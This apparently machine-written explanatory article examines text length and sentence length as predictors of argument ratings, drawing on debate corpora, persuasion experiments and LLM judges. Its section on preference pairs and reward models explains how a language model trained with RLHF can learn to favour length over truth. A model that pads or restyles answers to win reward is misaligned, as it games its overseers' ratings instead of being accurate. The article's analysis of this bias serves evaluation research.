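# Text length and sentence length as signals of argument quality, and why they are easy to game

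## What are surface features, and what are they supposed to tell us about an argument?

Text length and average sentence length are among the simplest measurements of a piece of writing, and they predict fairly well which arguments people will rate as good. Both are surface features, which are properties a program can compute without understanding the text. Researchers have used them to grade essays, rank encyclopedia articles and predict which of two arguments a reader will prefer. They also influence the training of AI language models, often without the developers intending it, because that training depends on people's ratings of text.

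A writer can change a surface feature without changing the argument. A student who gets better marks for longer essays can write longer essays, and a language model rewarded for length can do the same, without either becoming more truthful.

### Counting characters, words and sentences

Text length is the number of characters, words or tokens in a text (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process). Average sentence length is the number of words divided by the number of sentences. *On the Contribution of Discourse Structure on Text Complexity Assessment* (2017) lists both as surface features and separates them from measures of how the parts of a text connect, such as the number of pronouns per sentence.

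Researchers usually measure more than text length and sentence length. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) tried to predict how experts had scored 304 arguments from debate websites. They counted characters, syllables, tokens, phrases, sentences and paragraphs, then took the ratio of every pair. Plain length is still the most popular measure, though. A literature review, *Automatic Quality Assessment of Wikipedia Articles* (2023), lists 61 uses of an article's character count and 12 of its mean sentence length.

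A readability score combines sentence length with some measure of word difficulty to estimate how hard a text is to read. The Flesch-Kincaid grade is the one this topic needs most:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a text that scores 8 should suit an average eighth-grader, who is about 13. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, derived the formula's weights by testing 531 US Navy trainees on 18 passages from training manuals. They deleted every fifth word and asked the trainees to fill the gaps. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half the readers filled at least 35 percent of the gaps correctly, and a regression found the weights that best reproduced those grades. The formula therefore estimates who can follow a passage, and the accuracy of the passages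 played no part in fitting it.

Among other readability formulas, the Automated Readability Index uses keystrokes per word instead of syllables, and the Fog Count gives extra weight to words of three or more syllables. Unlike these, the older Flesch Reading Ease score is higher for easier texts.

### Two arguments about summer

Suppose someone asks whether northern summers are warm because Earth is then closer to the Sun. Here is a short answer:

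> Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. So closeness to the Sun cannot be what makes northern summers warm.

And here is a long one:

> Earth travels around the Sun on an oval path, so its distance from the Sun changes during the year. Anyone who has sat beside a stove knows that a body receives more heat when it moves closer to the source. Earth comes closest to the Sun at the beginning of July, when northern countries have long, bright days. The warmth of a northern summer therefore comes from being closer to the Sun.

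The short argument is sound. The long one has a false premise in its third sentence (Earth comes closest to the Sun in early January) and arrives at a false conclusion. Their surface features look like this:

| Feature | Short argument | Long argument |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, with spaces | 113 | 421 |
| Words | 21 | 80 |
| Sentences | 2 | 4 |
| Average sentence length, in words | 10.5 | 20 |
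| Syllables | 28 | 105 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 4.2 | 7.7 |

The grade is 0.39 × 10.5 + 11.8 × (28 / 21) − 15.59 for the short argument and 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × (105 / 80) − 15.59 for the long one. Their words average nearly the same number of syllables, 1.33 and 1.31, so the whole difference in grade comes from sentence length. A length baseline, a predictor that always picks the longer of two texts, would pick the long argument. Correcting the date in its third sentence from July to January would invalidate its reasoning but barely change any number in the table.

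Punctuation alone can change the grade by more than that. These two sentences have 12 words each: "The council closed the pool in March because the roof was leaking. Swimmers now take a bus to the next town for their lessons." Together they have 29 syllables and a grade of 3.3. If a semicolon replaces the first full stop, a program that ends sentences only at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks will count one sentence of 24 words. The grade rises by 0.39 × 12, or about 4.7, to 8.0, although the text makes the same claims.

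Whether the trick works depends on the counting rule. Convert Case's *Online Sentence Counter* splits text only at those three marks, so the semicolon would work there. Under the instructions of Kincaid and colleagues, a semicolon usually ends a sentence, and the grade would stay at 3.3. *Readable language in insurance policies* (Florida Statutes, 2023), which requires policies to score at least 45 on Flesch Reading Ease, also counts a semicolon as the end of a sentence. But joining the pool sentences with a comma and "and" would work under Florida's rule, and would lower their Reading Ease score from 92.4 to 79.9.

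### Why anyone uses them

Flesch (1979), in *How to Write Plain English*, conceded that a readability formula may seem "a very crude way of dealing with writing", but defended it as based on how the mind takes in a page. Formulas are easier to defend on practical grounds. A computer can do the counting in a fraction of a second, and in 1975 a trainer with no equipment could do the Fog Count by hand. An insurer in Florida can also read the rule, do the sum and see why a policy failed, whereas most people can't work out why a neural network produced a given output. Users need no training data either. Someone had to collect the Navy's test results once, but anyone can now apply the formula to a new text without first paying people to rate a thousand similar ones.

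Although the formulas are open, tools that apply them can give different results. *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas* ran the same health texts through eight calculators and found that scores from the same formula differed by up to 12.9 grades. Cleaning up the texts beforehand narrowed most of the gaps. Some of the disagreement comes from the rules themselves. *How to Write Plain English* counts a figure such as 1918 as one syllable, while Kincaid's team counted it as four, the way people say it.

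People mostly use these counts as proxies, which are quantities measured or rewarded in place of the one that matters. They hope the counts indicate the quality of an argument, roughly because a longer text has room for more reasons and evidence, and a longer sentence can use "because" or "unless" to show how one claim bears on another. A readable text suggests that the writer took care. *Feature Analysis for Assessing the Quality of Wikipedia Articles through Supervised Classification* (2018) gives a similar reason for including readability scores, which is that a good article should be understandable and no more complex than necessary.

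Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, report that longer average sentence length goes along with more connecting words, but they mainly object that people mistake this correlation for a cause. An editor who splits sentences to get a lower grade level also removes the connecting words. Their example is "I moved the switch. The lights went off." The split version gets a better readability score, but it no longer shows whether the lights went off because someone moved the switch or someone moved the switch because the lights went off. They also describe a study of jury instructions in which simpler words and shorter sentences left listeners remembering no more than before, and sometimes less.

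Kincaid and colleagues, the Navy researchers, remarked that writers can fairly easily change the score of a formula that counts sentence length by cutting sentences in two. They kept sentence length anyway because it helped predict how difficult a passage was. In one of their formulas, it raised the share of the variation in difficulty that they could explain from 41.6 to 57.6 percent. This was a reasonable choice for grading existing manuals, because their writers had not been writing for the score.

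### Approved, sound, true

A "good" argument can mean several things, and a surface feature may track one of them but miss the others. Judged quality is the rating or preference that a judge gives an argument, deserved or not. An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. Truth is a property of individual claims, so a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad.

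A judge can reject a sound argument. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors, and the contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors that doesn't have the car, then offers a swap to the remaining door. The contestant's first pick is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong the remaining door has the car, so swapping wins two times in three. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but a judge who feels sure that two closed doors mean even odds will still mark the argument down. A longer explanation may or may not help.

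An unsound argument can have a true conclusion. For example, "Earth stays at exactly the same distance from the Sun all year, so closeness to the Sun cannot be what makes northern summers warm" reaches a true conclusion from a false premise. A well-supported conclusion can also be false if the support falls short of proof. If a bus has been on time on 95 mornings out of 100, we have good reason to expect it on time tomorrow, but it may still be late.

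The long argument about summer can be judged good even though its conclusion is false. A reader who does not remember when Earth is closest to the Sun sees an orderly explanation with an everyday comparison, and may well accept the conclusion.

Most research on argument quality measures how good people judge an argument to be, even when the labels suggest something more ambitious. *Automated Evaluation for Student Argumentative Writing* (Wang, Lee and Park, 2022) surveys the datasets available for student essays. One dataset scores "argument strength", which its creators defined as how well an essay argues for its thesis and convinces its readers, so a single score combines logic and persuasion. Another asks annotators only whether the premises give enough support, and they answered yes for 681 of 1,029 arguments. That is closer to soundness, but an argument with a false premise can still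 pass.

In the corpus that Wachsmuth and Werner used, three experts scored each argument from 1 to 3 on 15 dimensions, grouped under cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable as true, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. It is effective if it persuades, and reasonable if it contributes to settling the issue, which includes dealing with the other side. Cogency is the nearest of the three to soundness, but a cogency score is still an expert's opinion, and the experts often differed. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

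### How a rating becomes a training signal

Developers also use judgments of a text's quality to decide what a language model will write next.

The usual raw material is the preference pair. A judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer stores the pair with a note of which answer won. Developers then train a reward model on many thousands of such pairs. This is a model that gives any answer a single number, its score. A common way to fit it is to assume that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

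P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two texts have equal scores, the reward model assigns each an even chance of being chosen. If one leads by a point, its chance is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the model to make these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The method is affordable because no person has to read these new answers.

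Suppose four out of five judges prefer the long argument about summer to the short one. The training data will record four votes for the long argument and one against, but not the false premise. The reward model is trained to predict votes like these across all its pairs. If the longer argument often wins, the model can easily learn to favor length, whether or not the judges cared about length.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often replace them with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts. They can use its verdicts to make the same preference pairs or to rank finished models. Like a person's verdicts, these measure judged quality, and an LLM judge can approve a false premise about the Sun for much the same reasons as a person.

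## How well do text length and sentence length predict judges' ratings?

Text length predicts people's ratings of arguments fairly well, while average sentence length hardly predicts them at all. In the first large collection of argument pairs labelled for convincingness, people preferred the longer argument 77 percent of the time. The first programs trained on these pairs used thousands of features, but predicted people's preferences only about as accurately as length alone. Length is a weaker predictor of which replies change minds on Reddit, and it is nearly useless for predicting which of two similarly long sentences people will prefer.

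### The UKPConvArg corpus

Habernal and Gurevych (2016) introduced the UKPConvArg collection in *Which argument is more convincing?*. They took posts from two debate websites, createdebate.com and procon.org, on 16 topics such as school uniforms and banning plastic water bottles. They counted each side of a topic as a separate debate, which gave 32 debates. They sampled about 30 posts from each debate and paired every post with every other post in the same debate. A debate with 32 posts has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, so 32 debates of that size have about 16,000.

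Both posts in a pair argue for the same side, so annotators could not just vote for the side they agreed with. They picked the more convincing post and wrote down a reason. Chalaguine and Schulz (2017) report in *Assessing Convincingness of Arguments in Online Debates with Limited Number of Features* that a post won if at least three of five annotators chose it. The label records convincingness, which is quality as judged by people asked which of two arguments is more persuasive.

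Habernal and Gurevych (2016) then cleaned the votes, finding unreliable labels with the rule that people who prefer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The cleaned version, published in *UKP Convincing Arguments v1*, has 11,650 pairs and no ties, and most accuracy figures for this corpus come from it. It leaves out about a quarter of the pairs, probably including many that the judges found hard, so accuracy on all the pairs would likely be lower.

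The same release includes an individual score for each of 1,052 arguments. Habernal and Gurevych computed these scores from the pairs with a version of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. An argument scores well if judges preferred it to other arguments that score well.

### Picking the longer argument

Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Convinced?*, tested the length baseline on the cleaned pairs, measuring length in characters. They compared it with programs trained on the labels of 31 debates and tested on the remaining one. Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, had already found nearly the same figure for length on these pairs, 77.3 percent.

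| Predictor | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always giving the same answer | 50% |
| Recurrent neural network | 76% |
| Longer argument | 77% |
| Support vector machine | 78% |
| Neural network of Gleize and colleagues | 81% |
| Summed word vectors of Potash and colleagues | 82.5% |

The support vector machine is a standard program that learns how much weight to give each feature. Habernal and Gurevych gave theirs a very large set of features, including word sequences, parts of speech, sentiment and spelling. Gleize and colleagues put the number at 32,000, while Chalaguine and Schulz put it at 64,000. With all these features, the program scored one percentage point higher than a character count. The recurrent network, which reads the words in order, scored slightly lower than the character count.

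Later models did better. The best one in the table represents each word as a list of numbers and adds up the lists for each argument, ignoring word order. It beats guessing by 32.5 points, compared with 27 for length alone. This 5.5-point gap overstates how much the two methods differ, because the sum tends to grow with the number of words and so partly reflects length.

Accuracy varied widely between the debates behind these averages. Chalaguine and Schulz trained a small network on five features, of which word count was by far the strongest. This network got 89 percent of pairs right among posts in favour of banning plastic bottles, but only 62 percent among posts defending evolution against creationism. The recurrent network got 77 percent in the evolution debate, so the judges there must have responded to something in the text besides its length.

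Potash and colleagues used these differences between debates to investigate what the support vector machine had learned. They correlated its accuracy in each debate with that of length and got 0.96, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. They concluded that most of the program's predictive power comes from text length. This is the more likely explanation, because the recurrent network's accuracies in the same debates correlate only 0.51 with those of length. A high correlation could also arise if some debates were easier for any predictor, or if the two predictors did well in the same debates but got different pairs right.

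Gleize and colleagues also used the annotators' stated reasons to compare their network's errors with those of the length baseline. The network made fewer errors when annotators objected that the losing post was off topic or just a rant, but more when they preferred a post for its details and examples, which usually make it longer. In *What makes a convincing argument?* (2016), Habernal and Gurevych found from annotators' explanations that details and examples were by far the most common reason for a preference.

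### Correlations with the ranking

Researchers have also compared length with the scores of single arguments. They usually report two correlations, which both run from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely their rankings match.

Potash and colleagues came to length by a detour. They began with Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the characters of a text are:

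H = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of the text's characters that are c. Dividing H by the text's length gives its metric entropy, which Potash and colleagues expected to be high for random strings and spam and low for well-formed prose. Metric entropy had a Pearson correlation of 0.358 with the convincingness scores, while plain entropy had only 0.097. Because the two differ only in the division by length, they then tried 1 / length by itself, which is why their length feature takes that form. Its correlation was 0.353, almost the same as that of metric entropy.

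The match is close because ordinary English paragraphs use letters in similar proportions, so their entropy varies little and metric entropy is roughly a constant divided by length. If the short and long arguments about summer both had an entropy of 4 bits per character, their metric entropies would be 4 / 113 = 0.035 and 4 / 421 = 0.0095, and the whole difference would come from their lengths.

The sign of the correlation is puzzling, though. As a text gets longer, 1 / length gets smaller, so a positive correlation should mean that shorter arguments score higher. But in the pairs, the longer argument usually wins. Potash and colleagues do not explain the sign. They may have reported only the size of the correlation, or used scores in which a lower number is better. Either way, readers have to infer the direction of the relationship from the pairs.

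Using 1 / length also makes the Pearson correlation give far more weight to differences between short texts. Going from 100 to 200 characters lowers 1 / length by 0.005, but going from 1,000 to 1,100 lowers it by only 0.00009. Spearman's correlation avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the texts. Replacing length with 1 / length reverses that order, which changes the correlation's sign but not its size.

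Gleize and colleagues later reported a much higher Spearman correlation for length, 0.62 against the 0.425 of Potash and colleagues. This doesn't show that length had become a better predictor. Potash and colleagues compared their results with those of Habernal and Gurevych, who had put the arguments from all 32 debates into one list. Gleize and colleagues computed a correlation within each debate and averaged the results. The other two predictors also do better on the second calculation:

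| Predictor | All debates in one list: Pearson | All debates in one list: Spearman | Average over debates: Pearson | Average over debates: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.270 | 0.354 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Support vector machine | 0.351 | 0.402 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Text length (as 1 / length in the single list) | 0.353 | 0.425 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

A small example shows how the method of calculation can matter this much. Suppose the arguments in one debate have 100, 200 and 300 characters and score 1, 2 and 3, while those in another have 400, 500 and 600 characters and get the same scores. Within each debate, longer arguments always score higher, so the average Spearman correlation is 1. When all six are ranked together, the 400-character argument scores only 1 although it is longer than every argument in the first debate, and the correlation drops to 0.48. The annotators only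 compared arguments within a debate, so the average over debates is closer to what they were asked to judge.

On that calculation, length ranks arguments better than the support vector machine does and comes close to the best models, which reach 0.67. But its Pearson correlation is the lowest of any method that Gleize and colleagues list, so although length predicts the order of arguments well, it predicts the size of the differences between them poorly.

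### A similarity score that may have been counting words

Potash and colleagues also tried to use outside knowledge. They hoped that arguments resembling Wikipedia articles would be better supported, or at least better written. They added up the word vectors in each argument and in each article, then took the dot product of the two sums, which is larger when the two vectors are long and point the same way. An argument's score was the total of its dot products with all the articles, and they predicted that the argument with the higher score would win.

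The method got 76.3 percent of pairs right with 30 articles chosen to fit the debate topics, and 76.4 percent with about 38,000 random articles. If the score had measured how well arguments matched relevant facts, accuracy should have fallen when random articles replaced the relevant ones.

The formula suggests what the score was measuring. Write W for the sum of all the article vectors and e₁ to eₙ for the vectors of an argument's n words. Then:

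score = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) · W = n × (average of eᵢ · W)

The score is the number of words times their average match with Wikipedia as a whole. As long as a typical word has a positive match, adding words raises the score, regardless of what the writer claims. W is a sum over a lot of ordinary English, so it probably points in much the same direction whether the articles are random or chosen.

Across debates, the accuracy of the similarity score correlates 0.92 with that of length, which fits this explanation. Potash and colleagues considered a related explanation, that longer texts produce larger sums, but they had a good objection to it. The version of the score they built from plain word counts should grow with length in the same way, yet its accuracy correlates only 0.53 with that of length.

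The objection isn't decisive, because when both texts are lists of word counts, each word in the argument adds one point for every time it appears in the articles. "The" therefore adds far more than "transportation", and the score mostly reflects how many very common words the argument has, which is a noisier measure of its length. Dividing each similarity score by the argument's word count would be a simple way to settle the matter. If accuracy then fell to near 50 percent, it would show that the Wikipedia articles had contributed almost nothing.

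### Pairs of similar length

Gleize and colleagues at IBM built a second collection, in which length could have little effect on the judgments. IBM-EviConv consists of 1,884 sentences from Wikipedia, each giving evidence for or against a position on one of almost 70 topics. The researchers paired sentences on the same topic only if the longer one was at most 30 percent longer than the other. For each pair, ten annotators chose the sentence they would rather use in a conversation. After dropping unreliable annotators and pairs without a clear winner, the researchers had 5,697 pairs.

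Picking the longer sentence was right for 53 percent of the test pairs, slightly less often than always giving the more common answer. The paper's neural network was right for 73 percent. People don't always agree either. In a pilot, crowd annotators and IBM's in-house annotators chose the same sentence in 84 percent of the pairs where both groups had a clear preference.

The fall from 77 to 53 percent is partly due to the design, because a difference as small as 100 versus 115 characters gives little indication of which sentence judges will prefer. The texts also differ. UKPConvArg has posts of very uneven quality, while IBM-EviConv has single sentences that Wikipedia's editors have already improved, and in almost half of its pairs the two sentences take opposite sides. The 24-point gap therefore does not measure how much length alone matters to judges.

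The 73 percent is more informative because it shows that people's preferences follow other patterns in the text that a program can learn. The in-house annotators said they looked at how reliable the source was and how specific the information was. In the pairs the network got right, words about studies, polls and court rulings were more common in the winning sentences. Such words are a better reason than length to prefer a piece of evidence, but a writer can also add them to a false claim.

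Although the network was trained only on pairs of similar length, it was still right 69 percent of the time on 458 extra pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 percent.

### What experts' scores add

Crowd workers read quickly and might therefore favour long posts, so experts' ratings are worth checking too. Wachsmuth and Werner used 304 arguments sampled from the same UKPConvArg posts, but scored by experts who were asked different questions.

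Wachsmuth and Werner trained a program to predict the experts' average score from the text, holding out one topic at a time. They measured how far its predictions were off, on average:

| Features used to predict overall quality | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| None (always predicting the average score) | 0.45 |
| Readability and spelling | 0.44 |
| Word sequences | 0.39 |
| Pronouns, sentiment and similar signs of subjectivity | 0.37 |
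| Length | 0.36 |
| All features | 0.37 |
| All features except length | 0.37 |

Length alone predicted the ratings as well as all the features together. It was still only moderately useful, since it cut the error by a fifth, and an error of 0.36 is large on a scale from 1 to 3. It helped more with some logical dimensions than with rhetorical ones. It cut the error from 0.39 to 0.30 for whether the premises are sufficient for the conclusion, but only from 0.40 to 0.38 for clarity. This makes some sense, because a longer post has more room for support but isn't necessarily clearer.

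Leaving out the length features did not worsen predictions of overall quality. Length may still have mattered, because other features can stand in for it. For example, the spelling features include the raw number of errors, and a long post has more chances to contain one. Wachsmuth and Werner treated length's predictive strength as a bias in the corpus that casts some doubt on the experts' scores, but they accepted that a good argument may need a certain number of words.

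Some experts' scores were also easier to predict than others'. When Wachsmuth and Werner trained the program on one expert at a time, it learned the third expert's scores best and made hardly any significant gains on the second expert's, except on a few dimensions such as overall quality. An expert may be predictable because she applies her standards consistently or because surface features influence her more. The third expert's overall quality scores were also by far the closest to the majority's, which suggests she was consistent. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and all three could share a preference for longer posts.

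### Replies that changed someone's mind

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) used these deltas to study persuasion. Because a delta comes from the person whose opinion was challenged, it measures persuasion more directly than a stranger's verdict on which of two posts is more convincing.

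Tan and colleagues paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one that used similar words in the same discussion. This gave them 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing. They left out opening replies of fewer than 50 words, many of which only asked for clarification.

Word count alone picked the successful opening reply 60 percent of the time. It was right 66 percent of the time when it included everything a challenger wrote in the exchange. The second figure needs some caution, because a poster who is warming to an argument may answer more and so prolong the exchange. Some of the extra words may therefore be a result of successful persuasion.

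Length is clearly a weaker signal here than in UKPConvArg. One possible reason is that fewer pairs consist of a real argument and a single line, because the forum's moderators remove low-effort posts and the 50-word minimum excludes the shortest replies. Matching replies by vocabulary may also make them more alike in other ways.

Tan and colleagues improved on word count by about five percentage points by comparing the wording of a reply with that of the original post. Successful replies used more content words that were not in the post. The researchers then cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Because the replies were now equally long, word count scored only 50 percent, but the comparison of wording still reached about 64 percent. Some features of a persuasive reply therefore remain after its extra length is removed, even though the cut can also remove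 its best point.

### Sentence length on its own

Few studies test average sentence length separately, and the most useful test is by Chalaguine and Schulz. They trained their small network on the UKPConvArg pairs with one feature at a time, using half the data for training and half for testing, then swapping the halves:

| Feature | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 75% |
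| Number of sentences | 65–70% |
| Average words per sentence | 50–55% |
| Readability | 50% |

A text's word count is its number of sentences times its average sentence length, and the number of sentences accounts for nearly all of word count's power to predict judges' ratings. Long posts seem to get higher ratings mainly because they have more sentences, and longer sentences contribute little.

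The readability result also supports this, because readability scores depend heavily on sentence length. Wachsmuth and Werner's expert ratings add some support, since ten readability scores and several spelling features together lowered the error in predicting overall quality by only 0.01. Their length features did much better, but these include both plain counts and ratios such as words per sentence, so the result doesn't show how much the counts and the ratios each contributed.

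On ChangeMyView, Tan and colleagues found no significant difference in Flesch-Kincaid grade between successful and unsuccessful opening replies. They did find a difference for full exchanges, but their table shows lower grades for the successful side, which would mean easier text, while in their discussion they describe persuasive arguments as more complex. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the result can't be used as evidence that either longer or shorter sentences are more persuasive.

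Every text in IBM-EviConv is a single sentence, so picking the longer text also means picking the longer sentence. That choice was right only 53 percent of the time. But the sentences compared were similar in length, so this result doesn't show how well length would predict the choice between a sentence of 8 words and one of 40.

These results suggest that sentence length has little or no effect on ratings in these collections, and they do not show which direction a small effect would take. Sentence length is also hard to measure accurately in web posts, because many writers leave out full stops and a program then counts several sentences as one. Judges might also dislike both very short and very long sentences, which an average could hide.

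### Newer scoring models and LLM judges

Since these studies, researchers have moved from lists of features to language models that process the whole text. One of the best-known scoring models came from Project Debater, the IBM system that debated people live. Other researchers used the model to select good arguments until IBM closed access in May 2024. In *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater*, Zelch, Hagen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the scoring model by training BERT, an earlier language model, on IBM's public collection of crowd-written arguments, each rated by ten people.

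The reproduction of IBM's model had a correlation of about 0.53 with people's ratings, as the original did. On roughly 1,100 sentences from debate websites, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.90, so they agree with each other much more closely than with people's ratings. The 0.90 shows that the reproduction worked, but if the original had a weakness, the copy probably has it too. Both models gave middling scores to some sentences that were not arguments. The 0.53 can't be compared with the correlations for length in UKPConvArg, because the arguments and the scores are different. A fair comparison would need a length baseline on IBM's own arguments.

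Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested LLM judges on much longer texts, 631 debate speeches averaging 614 words. Expert debaters wrote some of the speeches, and older automatic systems generated the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how well it worked as an opening speech for its side. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to 23 language models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

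The better judges ranked the speeches much as people had, but gave lower scores. A large version of Alibaba's Qwen model gave the expert debaters about 4, as people did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human rating.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write new speeches, and five of the strongest judges rated these above the expert debaters' speeches. Much greater length is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers capped the new speeches at 600 words and cut sentences from the end of any that ran over. Presentation is a more plausible explanation, because GPT-4.1 wrote in tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether they would have preferred them too.

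Agreement with human rankings is the usual evidence that an LLM judge works, but it cannot show that the judge is free of length bias. If people overrate longer speeches, a judge that also overrates them will agree with people more closely than one that does not.

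## Why do people rate longer arguments more highly?

Longer arguments often contain more reasons and evidence, so readers have good grounds to prefer them. Readers who know little about a subject, or have nothing at stake in it, may also use length as a shortcut, taking a long argument for a strong one without examining it. Experiments offer some support for both explanations, but the evidence for the shortcut is statistically weak and is more about changes in people's opinions than about how they rate arguments.

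The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when a writer changes an argument:

| Change to the argument | If readers respond to content | If readers treat length as strength |
|---|---|---|
| More words, same reasons | No effect | Higher ratings |
| More good reasons | Higher ratings, mainly from careful readers | Higher ratings, mainly from careless readers |
| More bad reasons | No gain, perhaps a loss | Higher ratings |

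Both explanations predict that the longer of two debate posts will usually win, so the success of the length baseline on UKPConvArg isn't evidence for one over the other.

### The reasons annotators gave

In their explanations, annotators mentioned details and examples most often, which suggests that they responded to content. But Habernal and Gurevych, who sorted about 26,000 of these explanations, used one label for mentions of details, examples, better reasoning and greater depth, so the label doesn't separate the amount of support from its quality.

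These explanations are weaker evidence than they seem. An annotator who picked the longer post at a glance could still truthfully write that it had more details, because it probably did. She could also give credit for details without checking whether they were true. For example, the long argument about summer has more details than the short one, but its most important detail is false.

Laypeople expect many arguments to be more persuasive than a few, according to Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!*, which surveyed 249 people online. They may believe this about other readers without judging arguments that way themselves, but the finding makes it more plausible that people use length as a shortcut for judging quality.

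### Careful and quick reading

The shortcut explanation comes from dual-process accounts of persuasion, which hold that people form opinions in two ways. Chaiken (1980) called these systematic and heuristic processing in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*. Systematic readers work through the arguments and judge whether they support the conclusion, while heuristic readers apply a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right", and largely skip the arguments. The rule saves effort, but it sometimes leads readers to accept a bad conclusion or reject a good one.

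Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, similarly distinguished between a central and a peripheral route to persuasion. They expected people to examine arguments closely only when both motivated and able to do so, and they treated the amount of thought as a matter of degree. A peripheral cue is something that can sway a reader who has not examined the arguments. Their examples include an attractive speaker, an expert speaker and the number of arguments.

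Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggested that people may learn the rule that length implies strength if the strong arguments they have met were usually longer and more detailed. The shortcut would then exist because longer arguments do tend to have better support. For someone with that experience, trusting the next long argument is a reasonable bet, but it fails when the extra words add no support.

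### Adding more arguments

Chaiken tested how readers respond to extra arguments. In her experiment, 183 students read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. He gave either two or six arguments. Before that, he had either praised undergraduates or insulted them, which made him likable or unlikable.

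Some students expected to discuss the administrator's topic at a later session, so they had a reason to read carefully. Others expected to discuss a different topic. Chaiken measured how far their opinions moved towards his on a 15-point scale:

| Reader and speaker | Six arguments | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss the topic, likable speaker | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| Expected to discuss the topic, unlikable speaker | 3.28 | 0.48 |
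| Did not expect to, likable speaker | 3.16 | 1.98 |
| Did not expect to, unlikable speaker | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Students who expected to discuss the topic moved about 1.7 points further with six arguments than with two. They also spent longer on the text and remembered more of the arguments than the other students did. The other students moved only about 0.8 points further with six arguments, which was not statistically significant. They responded more to how likable the speaker was. This fits the content explanation, because the extra arguments had more effect on the students with a reason to read carefully.

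The evidence that involvement changed the effect of extra arguments is weak, though. Even if involvement made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

In a second experiment, Chaiken gave 80 students either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one from a likable speaker, again about a switch to trimesters. When the change was at least five years away, students moved 4.7 points towards the likable speaker's position but only 2.2 towards the unlikable speaker's. When it could come the next year, the five arguments were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly. Quick readers therefore aren't always persuaded more by a larger number of arguments, at least when they have another cue to go by.

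*The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1984) provides better evidence for the shortcut. Students received either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for requiring undergraduates to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. One strong argument was based on a study in which grades rose by 31 percent at a university with such an exam and by 8 percent at similar universities without one. One weak argument, quoted in *top 10 reasons*, was that requiring the exam only of graduate students is like racial discrimination.

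In one study, students read either three or nine arguments for a proposed exam. Students with little at stake agreed more after reading nine, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to take the exam agreed more after reading nine only if the arguments were strong. We would expect this if uninvolved readers are swayed by the number of arguments and involved readers judge their content.

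The effect of quantity does not always appear. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes an experiment that raised some students' involvement by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. It found no significant overall difference between nine arguments and three. The arguments were of moderate quality, which may have made any effect harder to detect.

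None of these experiments isolates the effect of length, because nine arguments contain more reasons than three as well as more words. An uninvolved reader might count the arguments and ignore how long each one is.

### Adding only words

Wood and colleagues came closer to isolating length by writing a long and a short version of each argument. The long versions averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 80. Both versions presented essentially the same information, and readers in a pretest rated them about equally strong.

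120 students listed facts they believed about environmental preservation and related things they had done. One or two weeks later, each read an interview in which a biology student gave three arguments against preservation. The strong arguments cited credible sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while the weak ones relied on sources such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company.

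The students then gave their own opinions on a 15-point scale, where a higher number means closer to the speaker's view. These are the averages, adjusted for what the students had thought beforehand:

| Facts and actions listed | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| More than 6 | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

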